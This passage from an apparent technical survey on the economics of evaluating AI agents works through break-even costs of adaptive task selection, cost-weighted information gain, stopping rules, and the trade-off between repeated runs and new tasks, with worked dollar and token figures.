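| Adaptive testing with an item response model | task-by-task earlier results | rollouts and grading, usually one at a time | rollouts |
| Traces without grading (Johnson and Helm) | traces and scores of earlier systems | rollouts only | rollouts and grading |
| Difficulty from the correct patch (Al-Haque and Johnson) | reference patches, and outcomes on other tasks | rollouts and grading | rollouts |
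| Active testing on images | a surrogate model | reference answers | reference answers |
| Select-LLM (Durmazkeser and colleagues) | every model's output on every query | reference answers | reference answers |
| Online version (Turrin and colleagues) | every model's output on each query as it arrives | reference answers | reference answers |
| Ensemble method for tuning (Yang and colleagues) | reference answers, and several rollouts per candidate measured | training rollouts | training rollouts |

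## When choosing tasks costs less than it saves

An evaluator who chooses her tasks well needs fewer rollouts, but she may have to pay for earlier results, for a surrogate model and for the time to build it. The tasks she picks may also cost more to run than average ones. Choosing saves money only if the total cost of choosing and running the tasks is less than the cost of a random sample that gives an equally precise answer.

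### The full account

Suppose she evaluates m systems. Choosing tasks costs F once, for work she can reuse, and s for each system. Each system runs k chosen tasks at an average cost of c′. A random sample with the same precision would need n tasks at an average cost of c. Choosing is cheaper if

F/m + s + kc′ < nc.

The one-off cost F shrinks as she spreads it over more systems, and she breaks even at

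m = F/(nc − s − kc′).

If the bottom of that fraction is zero or negative, no number of systems is enough.

Johnson and Helm's results give values for n and k. On SWE-bench Verified, 20 adaptively chosen tasks with an item response model were about as accurate as 105 random ones. At $3.26 per rollout, running 85 fewer rollouts saves $277 per system. The earlier results came from a public leaderboard, so F included no new rollouts. But other people had run 107 systems on 500 tasks each, which would cost about $174,000 at the same price. An evaluator who had to pay for those runs herself would break even after about 630 new systems, and the benchmark would probably be obsolete long before then. If she needed the 107 scores anyway, the runs wouldn't count as a selection cost.

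BestRand draws many random subsets of tasks and keeps the most typical one. To choose 50 tasks, it needs runs from only five earlier models, which would cost $3,260. It saves about 12 rollouts ($41) per system, so it breaks even after about 80 systems.

### When choosing took most of the tokens

In the multi-agent tuning study, Yang and colleagues used 0.80 million tokens to choose training tasks and 0.12 million to train, so choosing took 87% of the total. Scoring the candidates took 150 rollouts and training took 20, with each rollout using 5,000 to 6,000 tokens. The share used for choosing was even higher for larger groups of agents.

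| Benchmark and model | Agents | Choosing (million tokens) | Training (million tokens) | Share spent on choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GPT-4.1-nano | 6 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 87% |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1-nano | 10 | 2.80 | 0.20 | 93% |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1-nano | 20 | 13.00 | 0.60 | 96% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4.1-nano | 5 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 88% |
| HumanEval, GPT-5-nano | 5 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 78% |

With six agents, three of them misleading, systems tuned on random tasks scored about one point lower than those tuned on chosen tasks at a similar total budget. On MMLU, they didn't catch up even with substantially more tokens than choosing and training had used together. Accuracy rose a little as Yang and colleagues added random tasks, then fell. This supports choosing, but the break-even formula still lacks a value for n, because no amount of random training they tried reached the same accuracy, and they acknowledge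 that they did not find the break-even point. For 10 and 20 agents, they compared only equal training budgets. Including the tokens used for choosing, the systems tuned on chosen tasks had used 15 and 23 times as many tokens as those tuned on random tasks.

Tuning also removes links between agents, so the system uses fewer tokens. The untuned group of ten used 2.4 million tokens on the 153 test questions, and the tuned groups used 1.2 million, whichever tasks they had trained on. Tuning on random tasks used 0.2 million tokens, which this saving makes up after 26 questions. Tuning on chosen tasks used 3.0 million, which takes about 380 questions to make up. Since both save the same number of tokens per question, only better accuracy can justify the extra 2.8 million. Tuning on chosen tasks scored 0.9 points higher, but with 13 runs on random tasks and 11 on chosen ones, the standard error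 of the difference is also about 0.9 points, so the gain may be due to chance. If it is real, the extra tokens are trivial for a system that answers 100,000 questions, since they add only 28 per question.

### Buying a cheap prediction first

An evaluator without earlier results could get a rough prediction for each task, for instance by running a smaller model in the same scaffold. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* works out when paying for these predictions helps. The paper is about cheap and expensive graders, but the algebra also applies to cheap and expensive rollouts. The evaluator gets a prediction for every task, runs the expensive system on a random share of them, and uses the differences between results and predictions on those tasks to correct the average prediction, as in AIPW.

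Let V be the variance of the expensive outcomes, M the mean squared error of the predictions, and h and g the costs of an expensive rollout and a prediction. The best share of tasks to run is

π = √((g/h) × M/(V − M)),

provided that M is less than h/(h + g) of V. Otherwise she should run every task. With rollouts at $3 and predictions at 30 cents, the limit is 91% of V.

That condition is too generous as a break-even test, because it compares only plans that pay for a prediction on every task. The evaluator could also buy no predictions at all. Putting the best share into the paper's formulas for cost and error gives the cost relative to a plain random sample of equal precision:

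(√(M/V) + √((g/h)(1 − M/V)))².

This is below 1 only if M/V < ((h − g)/(h + g))², a threshold of 67% in the example. Predictions with an error of 80% of V would pass the paper's test but make the evaluation 7% more expensive. With an error of 50% of V, the evaluation costs 13% less, and she runs the expensive system on 32% of the tasks. If the same predictions were free, the saving could approach 50%. All of this assumes she can always draw more tasks, so the saving is smaller on a short benchmark.

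### Information per dollar

When tasks differ in price, an obvious rule is to rank them by expected information gain divided by cost. Suppose task A, the hard repair, costs $30 and has an expected gain of 0.531 bits, while task C, the simple edit, costs $1 and has an expected gain of 0.032 bits. A gives 0.018 bits per dollar and C gives 0.032, so C ranks higher.

The rule is right in this case. Thirty independent runs of C cost as much as one run of A and together provide more information than A does, at 0.62 bits even after allowing for their overlap.

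The rule can fail when cheap tasks measure something slightly different from what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose that 80% of strong systems and 20% of weak ones are good at short edits, and that systems with this skill pass a $1 editing task 90% of the time, while the others pass it 10% of the time. The first run provides 0.173 bits about whether the system is strong, almost ten times as much per dollar as A. But even knowing for certain whether the system has the editing skill would provide only 0.278 bits, so no number of editing runs can establish whether it is strong. An evaluator with $30 who follows the rule runs one editing task and can then no longer afford A, which would have provided 0.531 bits. To avoid this, she can compare whole plans that fit her budget, including spending it all on A.

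Dividing by cost favours cheap tasks too strongly when the goal is to estimate a success rate. To minimise the standard error for a fixed budget, the evaluator should divide each group's share under Neyman allocation by the square root of its cost per task. Suppose half of a large benchmark's tasks cost $1 each and the other half $16, and outcomes in both halves have a variance of 0.24. The evaluator should then run four times as many cheap tasks as expensive ones, whereas dividing by cost would give sixteen times as many. A budget of $340 covers 68 cheap tasks and 17 expensive ones, for a standard error of 6.6 points. Running 20 of each would cost the same but give a standard error of 7.7 points.

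### Robot trials and the cost of changing the scene

Trials on physical robots take human time because someone has to reset the scene after each one. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a cost-adjusted BALD score to choose which robot policy (the program that controls the robot) to test on which task. Their surrogate model starts with no earlier results. It predicts a distribution of outcomes for every pair of policy and task from the outcomes so far and the wording of each task's instruction, in which verbs get most of the weight.

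The method first runs every policy three times on one random task. It then scores each pair by

information gain / (1 + λ × cost of switching to the task),

where λ sets how much costs matter. It runs the best pair three times, retrains the surrogate and repeats. One step in ten is random. Anwar and colleagues tested this by replaying stored results from four datasets, two of them from a simulator with 50 tasks. They assigned each trial a cost of 0.5 units. Changing the task added up to 2 units in most cases, and 3 if it required a different robot.

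The published paper reports a 50% reduction "in estimates of the mean performance" for a fixed cost, presumably meaning the error of those estimates. The method predicted the full distribution of outcomes only marginally better than random choice did. The costs are rough assigned values, not measured hours of work.

Anwar and colleagues found that looking one step ahead was often not enough, because the formula assigns the whole switching cost to the first trial after a scene change. Suppose a trial in the current scene provides 0.2 bits, and five trials in a new scene would provide 0.5 bits each without overlapping. With λ = 1 and a switching cost of 2, the value is 0.2 for staying and 0.5/3 = 0.17 for moving, so the rule favors staying. But over all five trials, moving would provide 2.5 bits for 4.5 units, or 0.56 bits per unit, compared with 0.4 for staying. An agent evaluator faces the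 same problem if each code repository takes a long time to set up, and she can avoid it by scoring all the tasks from a repository as one batch.

### Deciding when to stop

A stopping rule needs an exchange rate between money and accuracy. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) makes this rate explicit in a method called GittinsEval, which searches for the best of many configurations, such as combinations of a model and a prompt. The method selects which configuration to test next, not which tasks to use.

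Each configuration gets a Gittins index, which is the guaranteed score at which the evaluator would be indifferent between accepting it and paying for more tests. Suppose a configuration has one batch of questions left and is equally likely to finish with a score of 50% or 70%. If the batch costs the equivalent of one percentage point, the index is 68%, because an even chance of gaining two more points is worth one point. If the batch costs four points, the index falls to 62%. An uncertain configuration therefore has a high index when testing it is cheap.

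GittinsEval tests the configuration with the highest index and stops when that configuration has completed the whole benchmark. If the user asks for a recommendation earlier, it picks the configuration with the highest estimated score minus one standard deviation, so a few lucky answers count for less. In the main experiments, every batch of eight questions had the same cost, equivalent to 0.08 percentage points of accuracy.

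Xie and colleagues replayed stored answers to four benchmarks, with 103 to 1,500 configurations on each. The recommended configuration was often almost as good as the best one after 1% to 2% of the cost of testing every configuration, and the stopping rule typically ended the search at 1% to 10%. They chose the exchange rate after trying several on the same benchmarks, and one version of the method also took its prior from results on those benchmarks.

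These percentages won't apply to a comparison of a few agent systems. On GSM8K, with 122 configurations and 1,000 questions, 1% of the full cost buys ten answers per configuration. With five agent systems and 50 tasks, it buys two or three rollouts in total. The stopping rule also requires at least one configuration to finish the benchmark, which takes 20% of the full cost if five systems are equally expensive. The method also assumes one price per configuration, but the cost of an agent's rollouts can vary greatly between tasks.

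An evaluator who wants one system's success rate can stop once her estimate is precise enough, but checking repeatedly can make an ordinary confidence interval unreliable. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such an interval is valid only for a number of queries fixed in advance. If a system's true rate is 60% and she checks a 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points, stopping the first time it excludes 60%, she will wrongly exclude the true rate about 19% of the time instead of 5%. The paper instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid whenever she stops, though each interval is wider than an ordinary one at the same sample size.

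*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method, so the posterior depends on the data and the prior but not on why the evaluator stopped. This holds only if the statistical model is right. The paper assumes that tasks are run in random order and warns that adaptive selection may make the decision to stop unreliable. For example, if a rule runs similar tasks first, their outcomes can agree closely long before the evaluator knows anything about the rest of the benchmark.

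### Charging the decisions to the same budget

Published savings often leave out the resources used to choose tasks. *CADAQUES* (Bravo-Abad, 2026) describes software that counts both experiments and the decisions about them against one budget, with separate limits for time, computing hours, money and tokens. The software records each step's expected resource use beforehand and its actual use afterwards.

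In a test problem from physics, three search methods each had ten seconds of computing time to find the critical temperature of a simulated magnet from noisy measurements. The most elaborate method, a Gaussian process, used 3.2% of its computing time to decide where to measure next. Its median error was 0.086, compared with 0.069 for random search, and the difference was not statistically significant. In three of ten runs it ended far from the answer, usually because one noisy measurement had looked like a peak. Deciding where to measure took too little time to explain these failures. An agent evaluator who has a frontier model read long traces before every choice could easily use a much larger share of the budget on choosing.

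The expected costs were also far too low. Bravo-Abad deliberately kept a cost estimate from a different computer, and the typical measurement cost 7.5 times as much as predicted. With the same error, an evaluator who budgeted for 100 rollouts could run only about 13. She can correct the estimate after a few rollouts if she records the cost of each. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) notes that stronger claims about cost need checked records for each task from larger public collections.

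### Another run or another task

With the same money, an evaluator can repeat a task or run a new one. Suppose that creating a task costs t and each run costs c. With N tasks and R runs of each, the squared standard error is (B + W/R)/N, where B is the variance between tasks and W the variance due to chance within a task. The cost is N(t + Rc). For a fixed budget, the best number of runs is

R = √((W/B) × (t/c)).

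On the coding problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), W/B was 0.28, so R is 0.53 × √(t/c). R exceeds 1 when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. But runs come in whole numbers, so running each problem a second time is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run.

On an existing benchmark, the task cost t is close to zero, so the evaluator should run every available task once before repeating any. Suppose instead that she has to write new tasks, and that a checked repair task costs $300 and a rollout $3.26. If W/B is 0.28, she should run each task five times. The repeated SWE-bench runs by Bjarnason and colleagues imply a W/B of about 0.88, in which case nine runs are best. She doesn't need an exact estimate of the task cost. If she chooses five runs based on her estimate, her interval is 9% wider than necessary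 if tasks actually cost a tenth as much, and only 1.3% wider if they cost ten times as much.

Repeating some tasks is useful even when tasks are free, because it shows how much chance affects the results. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of each task always have the same outcome, one run per task gives the exact score and saves 3,520 runs. But an evaluator who runs each task only once cannot know that the outcomes would agree, so the paper's method uses part of the budget for repeats.

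An evaluator could also give noisy tasks more runs than steady ones, but would first have to find out which tasks are noisy. *ProfBench* (2025) estimated this from 16 responses by each of four models, or 64 responses per prompt, before the main evaluation began. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses part of the evaluation budget for a first round and shares information between tasks, because a few runs of one task are little evidence of how noisy it is. For example, two runs of a task with a 50% success rate have the same outcome half the time, which makes the task look steady.

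### A budget for one evaluation

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate a new system's success rate on SWE-bench Verified with an average error of about 3.4 points. She gets earlier results from a public leaderboard and spends four hours, at $75 an hour, fitting an item response model to them and checking it. The chosen tasks cost 40% more than average, as tasks of middling difficulty did in *Evaluating More with Less*. She also runs 20 random tasks to test the model's predictions.

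| Expense | Random sample | Adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts for the estimate | 105 × $3.26 = $342 | 20 × $4.56 = $91 |
| Random tasks to test the model | – | 20 × $3.26 = $65 |
| Fitting the model, once | – | $300 |
| Total for the first system | $342 | $456 |
| Each further system | $342 | $156 |

For a single system, the random sample is $114 cheaper and also faster. If every rollout takes two hours, the random sample can finish in two hours on parallel machines, while choosing 20 tasks one at a time takes 40 hours. Choosing them in four rounds of five would take eight hours, but the choices would probably be slightly worse.

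Adaptive choice becomes cheaper with a second system, at $612 compared with $684. For ten systems, it costs $1,860 instead of $3,420. The price of a rollout matters as much as the number of systems. Under the same assumptions, adaptive choice pays for itself on the first system if an average rollout costs more than $5.26. At 20 cents a rollout, she would have to evaluate 27 systems to recover the $300.
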